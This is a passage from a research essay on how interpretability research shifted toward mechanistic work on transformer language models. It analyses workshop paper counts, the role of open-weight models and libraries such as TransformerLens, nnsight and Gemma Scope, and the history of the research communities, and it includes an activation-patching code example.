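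Atticus Geiger, a co-author of AxBench, had made a more basic objection at the interventions workshop. In *The Current State of Interpretability and Ideas for Scaling Up*, Geiger (2024) argued that the autoencoder approach neglects the tools of causal analysis, and proposed learning from activations recorded after an intervention. An ordinary autoencoder's training data doesn't include the effects of changing a feature, so nothing in training favours features that affect the output.

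### Did the number of sparse-autoencoder papers fall?

No fall is visible in the workshop programmes that list titles.

| Event | Titles that name sparse autoencoders |
|---|---|
| Interventions workshop, NeurIPS, December 2024 | 3 of 33 (9%) |
| Actionable Interpretability, ICML, July 2025 | 9 of 89 (10%) |
| NEMI, August 2025 | 6 of 75 (8%) |

The middle row comes from ICML's programme for a workshop on putting interpretability to use, and includes two titles with close variants of the term. BlackboxNLP was also steady, with two autoencoder papers in 2024 and two in 2025. These events have different audiences, and authors had probably started much of the 2025 work before the negative results came out. How researchers used autoencoders may be more informative than the counts. At the ICML workshop, they used them to remove knowledge from models, reduce toxic text, choose training data and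 study a radiology model. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues used a feature to make a model refuse harmful requests more reliably, but found that this also lowered its performance on ordinary tasks.

The NeurIPS 2025 mechanistic interpretability workshop would be the best place to look for a decline in autoencoder papers, but their share is unknown because NeurIPS's *Posters (Session 2)* (2025) shows no titles. The few papers that can be identified are a tiny sample. Stevinson (2025), in *NeurIPS 2025*, lists three. They cover how adversarial attacks exploit the overlap between features in superposition, how correlations in data shape the arrangement of such features, and a benchmark for generating fluent text that activates a chosen feature. Researchers were evidently still studying superposition, whether or not they were making less use of autoencoders, the main tool for undoing it.

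The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's *Reminder* (2025) welcomed replications, critiques and inconclusive results, and warned that papers which played down significant limitations would be rejected. BorisTheBrave's *My Trip to NeurIPS 2025* (2025) reports that the main talks either discussed the field's recent difficulties or offered a way forward, and describes the day as "very interesting, but not the most uplifting vision".

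### Circuits and features return to images

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace mechanistic interpretability partly to the study of features and circuits in image networks, which researchers later extended to language models. By 2025 researchers were applying methods from language-model research to vision. Of the 11 papers that Rott Shaham and colleagues published from the vision workshop at CVPR, six study image networks, four study models that combine images and text, and one uses a network to predict and control responses in the brain's visual areas.

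None of the 11 is mainly about saliency maps. Bozoukov applied sparse autoencoders to InceptionV1, the network in which Gorton had found curve detectors that earlier work had missed, to see whether the network's parallel branches specialise in different features. Olson, Hinck and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders to a vision transformer and compared its features with ImageNet's tree of categories, in which a terrier is a kind of dog. They found that the model's activations partly reflect that hierarchy, although an autoencoder has no access to it.

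Hesse, Fischer and colleagues split polysemantic channels, which are channels in an image network that respond to unrelated things, without using a second network. If one channel responds to both cars and flowers, different channels in the previous layer usually drive the two responses. The method makes two copies of the channel and gives each only the incoming connections for one concept. Longon studied how a network recognises the same thing at different sizes. In ResNet18, each block adds its output to its input, and some channels appear to carry a small version of a feature in the input and a larger one in the output, so their sum responds to both sizes.

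Language models dominated the lists, but some work used other types of model. Posters at NEMI covered protein models, music generators and text-to-image models, and a poster at the interventions workshop described steering a model that forecasts time series. The techniques can be used on any model whose activations researchers can read and change.

### Pragmatic and ambitious approaches at ICML 2026

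Lee and Arcuschin Moreno designed the programme of the third Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, at ICML in 2026, around a debate between "pragmatic and ambitious approaches". The ambitious aim, which is the original one, is a near-complete account of how a network computes its outputs. In 2025, BorisTheBrave heard speakers propose singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of how networks learn, as one way to achieve it.

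Researchers who take the pragmatic approach start with a goal, such as stopping a model from recognising tests, and look for a proxy task they can measure on current models. Members of Nanda's team may explore freely for about two weeks, but must then find a task that would show whether they have learned anything true and useful. The sparse autoencoder results are the main argument for this rule, since reconstruction scores had improved for months without revealing that a linear probe worked better. The risk is that the proxy is poor, and Barez and colleagues list the fidelity of proxies among the field's open problems. An advocate of the ambitious approach could add that probes and steering vectors work only for concepts someone has thought of, which is a serious limitation for anyone worried about behaviour nobody expects.

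Pragmatic researchers also define the field more loosely. Nanda counts careful investigation of a model's behaviour as suitable work for his team even when it doesn't use the model's internals. Such papers would fall under "other" in the categories used here, so fewer papers on interventions and circuits in a later list would not necessarily mean that mechanistic interpretability researchers had become less active.

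## How large the change was

Transformer language models were the main subject of 1% of the papers counted for 2016–2018 and 78% of those counted for 2024–2025. The share of papers built mainly around interventions, circuits or sparse autoencoders rose from zero to 42%. The table shows the earlier counts as percentages, which don't always add up to 100 because of rounding. "General workshops" covers the three WHI lists, the NIPS 2016 workshop and the NIPS 2017 symposium. The last column combines the NeurIPS 2024 interventions workshop with the CVPR 2025 vision workshop.

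| | General workshops, 2016–18 | BlackboxNLP 2018 | BlackboxNLP 2021 | BlackboxNLP 2024–25 | Interventions and vision, 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 106 | 33 | 43 | 63 | 44 |
| **Method family** | | | | | |
| Interpretable by design | 33% | 18% | 9% | 2% | 2% |
| Input attribution or surrogate | 30% | 18% | 12% | 11% | 0% |
| Concept attribution | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Probing | 1% | 18% | 23% | 16% | 7% |
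| Intervention on internals or circuit analysis | 0% | 0% | 2% | 27% | 43% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0% | 0% | 0% | 6% | 11% |
| Other | 36% | 45% | 53% | 38% | 36% |
| **Model type** | | | | | |
| Tabular, rule or tree model | 32% | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Image network | 16% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 16% |
| Recurrent network | 5% | 48% | 2% | 2% | 0% |
| Transformer language model | 0% | 6% | 77% | 89% | 61% |
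| Other or none | 47% | 45% | 19% | 10% | 23% |

The table omits the ICML 2024 mechanistic interpretability workshop because only a selected 13 of its 93 papers have labels. It also omits that workshop's NeurIPS 2025 successor because the programme doesn't show paper titles. Including them would probably raise the figures for the later years, both for language models and for work on model internals.

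### Change within workshops and replacement of workshops

An overall share can rise because authors at a continuing workshop change what they submit, or because one workshop ends and a different one begins. To separate the two, write the overall share in a period as

S = Σ wₖsₖ,

where wₖ is workshop k's weight (its fraction of all the papers counted in that period) and sₖ is the share of its own papers that study language models. Only BlackboxNLP (B) appears in both periods. The general workshops (G) appear only in the first and the interventions and vision workshops (N) only in the second. The change in S is then

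ΔS = w̄_B Δs_B + [Δw_B s̄_B + w_N s_N − w_G s_G],

where a bar means the average of the two periods and Δ the difference between them. The first term is change within BlackboxNLP. The bracket is replacement, including the growth in BlackboxNLP's weight.

In the first period BlackboxNLP had a weight of 0.24 and a language-model share of 0.06, and the general workshops had a weight of 0.76 and a share of 0. In the second period BlackboxNLP had a weight of 0.59 and a share of 0.89, while the new workshops had 0.41 and 0.61. The change within BlackboxNLP is therefore

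(0.24 + 0.59)/2 × (0.89 − 0.06) ≈ 0.34,

and replacement is

(0.59 − 0.24) × (0.06 + 0.89)/2 + 0.41 × 0.61 − 0.76 × 0 ≈ 0.42.

Together they make up the rise of 76 percentage points. The same calculation for the other rows gives these figures, all in percentage points:

| | Total change | Within BlackboxNLP | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer language model | +76 | +34 | +42 |
| Recurrent network | −14 | −19 | +5 |
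| Tabular, rule or tree model | −24 | 0 | −24 |
| Image network | −6 | 0 | −6 |
| Intervention, circuits or sparse autoencoder | +42 | +14 | +28 |
| Interpretable by design | −28 | −7 | −21 |
| Input attribution or surrogate | −21 | −3 | −18 |

The whole fall in tabular and image models came from some workshops replacing others. BlackboxNLP had no papers on either in 2018, so it could not have contributed to the fall. The 34-point change within BlackboxNLP was a switch from one kind of language network to another. These lists give no evidence that authors at any single workshop moved from tables or images to language models.

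That result partly reflects timing, since the last WHI list dates from 2018 and the first mechanistic workshop from 2024. Nobody can say what a WHI list from 2024 would have contained. WHI did change between 2016 and 2018, when its share of tabular papers fell from 50% to 18% and its share of papers on image networks rose from 4% to 29%. It also moved towards input attribution, but none of its papers studied a transformer language model.

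The weights are the weakest part of the calculation because they depend on which lists survive with titles. The change within BlackboxNLP contributes 20 points using only the early weights and 49 using only the late ones. Adding all 93 papers from the ICML 2024 workshop would lower BlackboxNLP's late weight to 0.32 and its contribution to 23 points. That would be between a quarter and a third of the total rise if at least 70% of the ICML papers studied language models, which seems a safe guess. Replacement therefore probably accounts for more than half of the rise, but the exact fraction is unreliable.

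The general workshops at ICML and NeurIPS and the later ones there could be treated as one venue under changing names, in which case about 70 of the 76 points would be change within venues. But the interventions and vision workshops are poor successors to WHI. The 2024 Interpretable AI workshop, which had talks on readable models, is a much better one, but its 30 papers cannot be sorted. Including them would put the late share of language models between 61% and 82%, depending on what they studied. If half of them were about tabular data, the late share of tabular papers would be 11% instead of zero.

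BlackboxNLP is better evidence on methods because it is a single series, and the share of its papers on interventions, circuits and sparse autoencoders rose from zero to a third. The methods changed later than the models. The share of papers on transformers rose by 83 percentage points, 71 of them by 2021, while the share on these methods rose by 33 points, 31 of them after 2021.

### Sorting the ambiguous papers differently

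These figures depend on what counts as work on internals, which specialists disagree about. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) says that the line between mechanistic and other interpretability "is not always clear". Probing is the main disputed case. Barez and colleagues list it separately from mechanistic methods but still cover it at length. In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) note that probing is much older than the mechanistic label, although many people now class it as a mechanistic method.

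The table shows the share of papers on internals under three definitions. The strictest definition excludes two doubtful papers from BlackboxNLP 2025 and uses the low estimate of 13 intervention papers for the NeurIPS 2024 workshop.

| Definition | BlackboxNLP 2018 | BlackboxNLP 2021 | BlackboxNLP 2024–25 | All lists, 2016–18 | All lists, 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubtful papers removed | 0% | 2% | 30% | 0% | 38% |
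| Interventions, circuits and sparse autoencoders | 0% | 2% | 33% | 0% | 42% |
| The same, plus probing | 18% | 26% | 49% | 5% | 54% |

Removing doubtful papers changes the results little. Counting probing as well makes the change at BlackboxNLP look more gradual, because nearly a fifth of the 2018 papers already qualify. It also reduces from 33% to 26% the part of the overall rise that came from within BlackboxNLP. Under every definition, the share rose by at least 30 percentage points at BlackboxNLP and by more across all the lists.

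The figures for model types are even less sensitive to how papers are classified. The early figure for transformers can hardly be far off, because transformers were introduced only in 2017. In the late lists, moving every paper from "other or none" to language models would raise their share from 78% to 93%. The early figure for image networks is less certain, and adding the four NIPS 2016 abstracts that plausibly involve images would raise it from 12% to 15%.

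### Counts from outside the workshops

Main conferences changed in the same direction, but on a much smaller scale. In *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) analysed 80,814 papers accepted to the main tracks of five conferences (ACL, CVPR, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) between 2017 and 2025. They used software to extract key phrases from titles and authors' keywords, then merge variants of the same term. "Mechanistic interpretability" appeared as a topic in 13 papers in 2023, 27 in 2024 and 100 in 2025, across three of the five conferences.

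The number of papers on the topic rose 3.7-fold from 2024 to 2025, while the conferences grew from 14,399 papers to 19,800. The topic's share of all papers therefore rose 2.7-fold, from 0.19% to 0.51%. Some of this increase may come from authors adopting the label, because the method misses papers on circuits or sparse autoencoders that never use the phrase. Khanbayov and Kurban excluded workshops, and warn that this may undercount topics that first appear there.

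In their figures, papers with "language model" as a key phrase rose from 944 in 2023 to 3,720 in 2025, or from 8% to 19% of the total. The language-model share in the late workshop lists was 78%. The two shares are not quite comparable, because a paper can study a language model without the phrase, but this does not explain all of the gap. Interpretability workshops had become far more concentrated on language models than machine-learning research in general.

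The field's size looks very different in searches of the wider scientific literature. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka searched Web of Science, a database of journals and conference proceedings, in spring 2025.

| Year | "Explainable artificial intelligence" | "Mechanistic interpretability" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 934 | 3 | 311 to 1 |
| 2023 | 1,274 | 9 | 142 to 1 |
| 2024 | 1,963 | 23 | 85 to 1 |

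Mechanistic interpretability grew proportionally faster than explainable AI, but between 2022 and 2024 its yearly count rose by only 20 papers, while explainable AI's rose by 1,029. The workshop lists alone are a poor guide to which kind of work was more common.

The ratio exaggerates the difference, though. Explainable AI covers many methods and applications. Much mechanistic work has appeared on blogs and forums, which the database does not index, and many relevant papers do not use the term. Searching for the bare phrase can also return papers on biology or engineering, where "mechanistic" has an older meaning. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka judged the Web of Science results accurate but sparse, and relied mainly on another database, Scopus, for their charts. Khanbayov and Kurban found 27 papers at a few conferences in 2024, more than the search of the whole Web of Science index returned.

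Methods seem to have changed less in language research as a whole than BlackboxNLP's lists suggest. *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (2024) surveys 2,009 papers that propose, use or discuss interpretability methods for text. A language model selected and labelled the papers from their titles and abstracts, and a human check of 100 papers found over 90% of the labels correct for each property. Among papers in language research, feature attribution fell from about 45% in 2017 to 30% in 2024. Asking models to explain themselves in words grew the most, from about 10% to 25%. Mechanistic work, including sparse autoencoders, made up only about 12% of papers over the whole period. BlackboxNLP's organisers and authors were evidently more interested in model internals than language researchers in general were.

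The same survey found that the share of papers using large language models rose from 2.5% in 2022 to 66.7% in 2024. At BlackboxNLP, 77% of papers already studied transformers in 2021. The survey evidently did not count most work on BERT as work on large language models, so the two results show the timing of different changes, first to transformers and then to large language models.

### Did older methods decline or move?

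A method's share of papers can fall while the number of papers using it rises. *From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam et al., 2024) found that the interpretability and analysis tracks at ACL and EMNLP, the two main language conferences, grew from 90 papers in 2020 to 160 in 2023. At that growth rate, feature attribution could lose a third of its share and still appear in more papers each year.

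The number of explainability papers at general AI conferences changed little from 2023 to 2025, but their share of all papers fell. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) used keywords to count papers on transparency and explainability at six conferences, and found 393 in 2023, 355 in 2024 and 405 in 2025. The three largest machine-learning conferences among the six, ICML, ICLR and NeurIPS, nearly doubled in size over those two years, according to Khanbayov and Kurban's totals. The keywords do not separate older methods from mechanistic ones, so the number of papers on older methods may have grown less than the total or fallen.

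Many of the older kinds of work now have their own conference. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Guidotti, Schmid and Longo, 2026) contains the proceedings of the third World Conference on Explainable AI, held in Istanbul in July 2025. Its 96 papers, chosen from 224 submissions, include sections on rule-based systems, feature importance, concepts and intrinsically interpretable models, all of which would have fitted the WHI calls of 2016 and 2017. The conference published almost as many papers as all the general workshops counted for 2016–2018.

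Other researchers use the older methods as ready-made tools, especially in medicine:

| Review | Finding |
|---|---|
| *Brain Tumor Segmentation and Grading on MRI Using Deep Learning* | 9 of the 19 studies from 2026 used Grad-CAM |
| *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging* | Grad-CAM made up 36 of 76 uses of explanation methods; SHAP made up 6 |
| *Machine Learning for the Analysis of Healthy Lifestyle Data* | 21 of the 22 studies that used explanation methods chose SHAP, with a marked rise in 2025 |

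Grad-CAM and an early version of SHAP were both presented at the NIPS 2016 workshop. A decade later, a paper that uses either method to check a tumour classifier is a medical paper, and researchers have little reason to send it to a machine-learning workshop. Some of these researchers also test whether the explanations help anyone. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviews clinician-centred evaluations, and 23 of its roughly 50 studies date from 2025.

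Input attribution therefore mostly moved from methods research into use, though its share of language research fell. There is less evidence on readable models. The Istanbul conference has sections on them and NeurIPS had a workshop on them in 2024, but these medical reviews mainly track explanations added to complex models, so we can't tell from them whether doctors are using more short rules and scoring sheets than in 2016.

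## Open models and software as causes

At BlackboxNLP, the share of papers built mainly around interventions, circuits or sparse autoencoders rose from 2% in 2021 to a third in 2024–25. One possible reason is that researchers gained access to models whose internals they could read. If so, new methods should follow releases of open-weight models, and research on internals should grow for every kind of model with open versions, including image models. Another possible reason is that software made the work easier. In that case, methods should spread soon after the release of libraries that support them, and researchers should use those methods mostly on models the libraries can load.

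### Which methods need a model's internals

LIME needs only a model's outputs on altered copies of an input, so a researcher can use it on a company's private model if the company's interface returns a score.

A probe classifies a model's activations, so probing requires access to them. Activation patching also requires a way to overwrite activations while the model runs. Training a sparse autoencoder takes billions of activations, and testing whether the model uses a feature requires putting an edited activation back into the model. Attribution patching also requires gradients, which can't be computed without the model's parameters.

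*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes the common pattern of researchers inserting their own code between the steps of a network's computation. Ordinary commercial interfaces don't allow this, but researchers can do it with a model whose parameters they can download. A company's own staff can also study models whose parameters aren't public, as Anthropic's researchers did in 2024 when they trained sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet.

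Access was also less of a problem when models were small enough for researchers to train their own. Barez and colleagues trace the study of activations back at least to 1991, when Jeffrey Elman analysed how the state of a small recurrent network changed as it processed a sentence. When probing became popular between 2016 and 2019, some of the work still used recurrent networks of this kind. Open weights became important once the most interesting models cost more to train than a university group could afford.

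### The main open-weight models and their dates

The table lists the releases that mattered most for these workshops. The last column uses two earlier samples: the 33 transformer papers at BlackboxNLP 2021 and the 13 ICML 2024 workshop papers that were sorted by method. A paper can count towards more than one model.

| Model | Developer and release | Parameters | Use in workshop papers |
|---|---|---|---|
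| BERT | Google, October 2018 | 110 and 340 million | 2021: 17 of 33 abstracts, counting close relatives |
| GPT-2 | OpenAI, in stages from February to November 2019 | 124 million to 1.5 billion | 2021: 2 of 33 abstracts; 2024: at least 4 of 13 papers |
| Llama | Meta, February 2023; Llama 2 in July 2023 | 7 to 65 billion in the first version | 2024: at least 1 of 13 |
| Pythia | EleutherAI, April 2023 | 70 million to 12 billion | 2024: at least 2 of 13 |
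| Gemma | Google, February 2024 | 2 and 7 billion in the first version | 2024: at least 2 of 13 |

BERT was clearly the most used model in 2021. GPT-2 leads in the 2024 sample, but that sample leans towards papers on the indirect-object circuit, which is in GPT-2 Small. Another model could have led across all 93 papers. Publicly shared sparse autoencoders also suggest that GPT-2 remained popular. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing autoencoder features, lists several sets of autoencoders for GPT-2 Small, including ones from OpenAI and Apollo Research, as well as sets for Pythia 70M and Llama 3.1 8B.

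Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues measured how far researchers lagged behind the newest releases. They took 184 papers on the internals of open-weight transformers from the citations of a 2024 review, and recorded the largest model in each and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns 25%. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% studied no model that scored 40% or more, although much better open models were available for part of that time. In 2019 and 2020, the median open language model released was 2.7 times the size of the median model studied. That ratio reached 67.7 in one year between 2021 and 2023, and was 10.3 in 2024.

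Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues had to estimate scores for some models, mostly relatives of BERT, from models of similar size. But this is unlikely to change the main result, and judging each paper by its largest model makes researchers look more up to date than they were. Most of the recent work in the survey did not need the newest open models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues partly attribute this to the engineering that large models require. Another likely reason is that GPT-2 Small takes little compute to run and researchers can build on years of earlier findings about it.

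### An experiment in TransformerLens

TransformerLens is a Python library that Neel Nanda first released in 2022 for studying GPT-style models. In TransformerLens' *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*, he patches GPT-2 Small on the indirect-object task. The notebook uses two sentences about John and Mary going to a store. In the "clean" one Mary then gives away a bottle of milk, so the next word should be "John". In the "corrupted" one John gives it away, so the next word should be "Mary". One step of the experiment looks like this, slightly simplified:

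```python
from transformer_lens import HookedTransformer

# 1. Load the model and write the two sentences
model = HookedTransformer.from_pretrained("gpt2-small")
text = "After John and Mary went to the store, {} gave a bottle of milk to"
clean, corrupted = text.format("Mary"), text.format("John")

# 2. Run the clean sentence and save (cache) its activations
_, saved = model.run_with_cache(clean)

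# 3. Define a hook that overwrites one activation
place = "blocks.5.hook_resid_pre"      # what enters layer 5
def patch(activation, hook):
    activation[:, 10] = saved[place][:, 10]   # 10 = the giver's name
    return activation

# 4. Run the corrupted sentence with the hook attached
output = model.run_with_hooks(corrupted, fwd_hooks=[(place, patch)])

# 5. Compare the scores of the two possible next words
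john = model.to_single_token(" John")
mary = model.to_single_token(" Mary")
margin = output[0, -1, john] - output[0, -1, mary]
```

A hook is a function that the library calls when the computation reaches a named point. According to TransformerLens' *The Hook System*, activations pass through that point unchanged by default, and the user can attach a hook to read, edit or replace them. Hooks attached with the command in step 4 last for one run, so an edit the user forgets to remove cannot affect the next experiment.

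Without patching, the margin for "John" over "Mary" is 4.276 on the clean sentence and −2.738 on the corrupted one, a difference of 7.014. The effect of a patch is (patched margin + 2.738) / 7.014. A patched margin of 0.77 gives 0.5, halfway from the corrupted result to the clean one.

The notebook repeats the patch at the start of each of the 12 layers and at every position in the sentence, for about 200 runs. In the early layers, only the giver's name matters, since it is the only word that differs. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 then move the relevant information to the last word, where the model makes its prediction. Wang and colleagues had found S-inhibition heads in the same two layers.

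Researchers could already do all of this with the hooks in PyTorch, the standard library for neural networks. But those hooks attach to whole modules of a network, and the places they can reach depend on how the model's code is written. TransformerLens gives the activations inside each layer standard names, so the same few lines of code work on many models. For example, *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) replicated a study that had used GPT-2 Small and Pythia 6.9B through TransformerLens, and added Llama 3.1 8B from the same library. The notebook describes TransformerLens as having just over 40 models, and it now supports more than 9,000.

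### Larger models and ready-made autoencoders

Researchers who use TransformerLens still need hardware that can hold the model. A model with 530 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, fills about a terabyte of memory on graphics processors, more than any single processor has. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues built two tools for this problem. The nnsight library records an experiment as a graph, which lists the operations and where each one reads from or writes to the model. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is a shared service that keeps large models loaded and runs these graphs on them.

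In one example, a researcher gives Llama 3.1 8B the words "The truth is the" and sets three numbers inside layer 16 to 10, and the model continues with "lie". Adding `remote=True` to the code sends the experiment to a service called NDIF, which returns only the results the researcher asked to keep. Many people can share one copy of a model because NDIF keeps their experiments separate and prevents them from changing the model's parameters.

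In tests of activation patching on models from 125 million to 66 billion parameters, the time to load a model on a rented or university machine grew almost in proportion to its size. On NDIF, a shared service, loading time was negligible because the model was already loaded. Sending the experiment over the network added a roughly constant delay, so NDIF was faster only for models of about 3 billion parameters or more. NDIF also patched much faster than Petals, an earlier sharing service that has to send activations to the user's computer and back.

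On local hardware, nnsight had no such advantage. Patching Llama 3.1 8B took 0.335 seconds with nnsight and 0.332 with TransformerLens, although loading the model took 6 seconds with nnsight and 21 with TransformerLens. NDIF's main contribution was therefore to let people without expensive hardware study large models. It doesn't give them access to closed models such as GPT-4, though a company could run the same system on its own servers without releasing any parameters.

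A probe takes little computation to train, but a full set of sparse autoencoders for a modern model was too expensive for most groups outside industry. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes a free set that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 models. The main release has more than 400 autoencoders, or over 2,000 counting versions with different levels of sparsity. It covers every layer of the 2- and 9-billion-parameter models and a few layers of the 27-billion-parameter model. Training the set took over 20% of the computation used to train GPT-3, or at least 6 × 10²² operations.

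Training a single autoencoder was also a large job. One with about 131,000 features trained on 8 billion tokens in batches of 4,096, or about 1.95 million steps. At 45 milliseconds a step on eight of Google's TPU chips, that would take about a day. The activations also needed a lot of storage. Each activation vector between layers of the 9-billion-parameter model holds 3,584 four-byte numbers, so 8 billion tokens fill about 100 tebibytes for one place in one layer. The project stored about 20 pebibytes in total, roughly 200 times as much.

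These figures overstate what a typical user saved, because few would have trained the whole set. A researcher interested in one layer of a small model could train their own autoencoder, as Kissane and colleagues did for GPT-2 Small. The saving was greater for anyone tracing a circuit through many layers. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2*, released on 19 December 2025, extended the coverage to every size of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and required about 110 petabytes of storage. It came out too late to affect any of the workshops counted here.

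### Testing the explanations against the dates

Open access to models explains researchers' choice of models better than their choice of methods. Researchers began examining BERT within months of its release, and by 2021 about three-quarters of BlackboxNLP papers studied transformers. Vig and colleagues used patching on GPT-2 as early as 2020, but patching was still rare at BlackboxNLP in 2021, although BERT and GPT-2 had both been open since 2019. ICML held its first mechanistic interpretability workshop five years after GPT-2's release.

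The access explanation fits research on image networks less well. Researchers could download trained image networks throughout the period, and some studied their internals. Barez and colleagues cite work from 2014 showing that early layers detect edges and later ones detect more complex patterns. Yet even with open weights available, none of the 16 papers on image networks at the general workshops of 2016–2018 was mainly about intervention.

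Newer releases fit the timing better, since Llama, Pythia and Gemma all appeared between the 2021 and 2024 BlackboxNLP lists. They probably encouraged some of the work. Pythia, for example, includes copies of each model saved during training, which researchers need to see when a circuit forms. But in the survey of 184 papers, most researchers continued to study weak models, which makes it hard to argue that they had been waiting for better open ones.

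The software explanation fits the dates better. TransformerLens came out in 2022, nnsight in 2023 and pyvene, another library for interventions, by 2024. Intervention papers at BlackboxNLP rose from 1 of 43 in 2021 to 9 of 35 in 2024. But there are no counts for 2022 and 2023, so it's unclear whether the rise began before or after TransformerLens. TransformerLens also worked only on language models at first, which would help explain why similar work on images grew more slowly.

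The organisers of the ICML 2024 Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop wrote on its website that introductory guides, coding tutorials, open code and easy-to-use packages were "a significant contributor" to the field's rapid growth, because they made it easier for newcomers to start. They also planned a hands-on tutorial in TransformerLens. The organisers were well placed to see who was joining the field, but their opinion is not neutral, because one of them, Nanda, had written TransformerLens.

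Software explains the spread of methods better than their invention. Activation patching was in use on language models two years before TransformerLens, and researchers had trained sparse autoencoders on language models by 2023, a year before Gemma Scope. The autoencoder papers at the ICML workshop could not have depended on Gemma Scope either, since they were submitted in May 2024 and Gemma Scope came out around the end of July. After its release, autoencoders' share of workshop titles stayed roughly level. Easy access may have both encouraged and discouraged work on autoencoders, because it also made critical tests easier. AxBench used Gemma Scope and found that autoencoders steered models worse than simple prompting.

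LIME and SHAP also suggest that easy software does not always make a method popular at workshops. Both had free, simple packages by 2017, and medical researchers adopted SHAP widely, but input attribution's share of workshop papers fell. A package that produces a finished explanation may mainly attract people who want to use that explanation, while one that lets researchers experiment on a model's internals gives them new questions to write papers about.

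### Demand for the tools

Causation could also run the other way, with interest in model internals leading people to build the tools. Nanda's account of why he wrote TransformerLens supports this. He had worked on Anthropic's interpretability team, which had an internal tool called Garcon for inspecting and editing large models. After leaving to do independent research, he was "extremely frustrated" by the freely available tools and wrote TransformerLens, taking its core features from Garcon.

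Interpretability researchers also produced many of the other resources. EleutherAI designed Pythia for studying how language models change with training and size. Kissane and colleagues released their autoencoders and a tool for exploring prompts with their ICML 2024 paper. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind made Gemma Scope, and its paper was one of the two autoencoder papers at BlackboxNLP 2024. Some toolmakers also had prominent roles at workshops. The New England Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Series' *NEMI 2024 Schedule* (2024) includes a talk on nnsight and lists two of the library's co-authors in other roles, with Koyena Pal giving the programme overview and David Bau the closing remarks.

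Even if demand led to the tools, the tools probably also brought in people who would otherwise not have started this work, although their number can't be determined from workshop lists. Anthropic's staff could do the work before 2022 because they had Garcon, but outsiders first had to build something similar. TransformerLens spared them most of that effort, and Nanda stressed that many open problems needed only a small model and a free online notebook.

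Work on Mamba, a non-transformer language model, is limited evidence that researchers could manage without ready-made tools. Nanda wrote TransformerLens for transformers, but Ensign and Garriga-Alonso adapted the standard methods to study Mamba in 2024. TransformerLens has since gained experimental support for Mamba.

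## Funding, new researchers and new questions as causes

Between 2017 and 2020, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) budgeted about $73 million for explainable AI. Three later grants from Open Philanthropy specifically for interpretability totaled less than $1 million. Researchers at the workshops still moved away from the methods DARPA had mostly paid for and towards studying model internals, so the size of the grants doesn't explain the change well. The success of language models and the arrival of researchers worried about AI risk explain more, although these researchers and their funders often had the same motives.

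### Circuit research moves from images to language

Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" for work on image networks that OpenAI researchers published between March 2020 and April 2021 as a series of web articles called Circuits. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) write in *Mechanistic?*, a history of the term, that Olah wanted to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps, which researchers increasingly distrusted. At the time, interpretability research was mostly about saliency, and machine learning researchers worked mostly on images. Saphra had found that over three times as many ICML 2020 papers cited the vision conference CVPR as cited any of the main language conferences.

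Researchers from the project then moved to Anthropic and began studying language models in 2021. They compared their task to recovering a program's source code from its compiled form. Earlier studies had examined single attention heads, but in their work on induction heads, which continue repeated patterns, these researchers explained how pairs of heads work together.

Many of the people who joined them came from outside language research, and some from outside machine learning. They often believed that language models could threaten human survival and that understanding the models better would reduce the danger. Until mid-2023 they mostly shared results on blogs and forums such as LessWrong, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops. Some opposed academic publication because it might help others build dangerous systems. This helps explain why the first academic workshop was not held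 until 2024, four years after the term was coined.

### Objections from language researchers

Language researchers had been analysing model internals since about 2016, using probes, attention maps and experiments on single neurons. They complained mainly that the newcomers ignored this work. In 2023 Yonatan Belinkov, a long-standing organiser of BlackboxNLP, wrote that one paper had failed to engage with about five years of research. Jacob Andreas joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again".

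In his 2022 guide to the field, for example, Nanda credited activation patching to ROME, a 2022 paper on editing facts stored in a model, although two groups had used the method on language models in 2020. Nanda also classed patching as mechanistic but not ROME, even though ROME relies on patching.

Language researchers had learned from experience that a probe can do well even on an untrained network. Anyone who hadn't read their papers could easily mistake a probe's success for evidence of what a network had learned. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that sparse autoencoders share a weakness with probes, because finding a feature doesn't show that the model uses it.

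In his guide, Nanda defended the distinction on the grounds that mechanistic work "feels distinct" in its culture and research taste, which is hard to test. A better defence is that the newcomers added results, such as the account of induction heads, and, as Saphra and Wiegreffe accept, attracted many more people to the subject. Both communities contributed to the isolation. Many language researchers didn't know about the forums, and the main language conferences had a preprint policy that discouraged the newcomers from submitting. Nanda conceded that his community had tried to publish at academic conferences but not at the specialist language venues.

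Saphra and Wiegreffe both work on the language side, so their account partly reflects that side's view, although they discussed it with Olah and Nanda. The complaint about rediscovery seems historically accurate to me, but the newcomers could still have helped cause the change, because methods can spread when new people take them up, whoever invented them.

The two groups have since moved closer together. Saphra co-authored the 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues, which describes scattered communities converging under the term "mechanistic interpretability". As a result, people now use the term more loosely. Saphra and Wiegreffe found it applied to research on causal steps inside a model, any research on model internals, the work of one community, and interpretability as a whole. Sorting workshop papers by method avoids most of this confusion.

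### DARPA and the earlier methods

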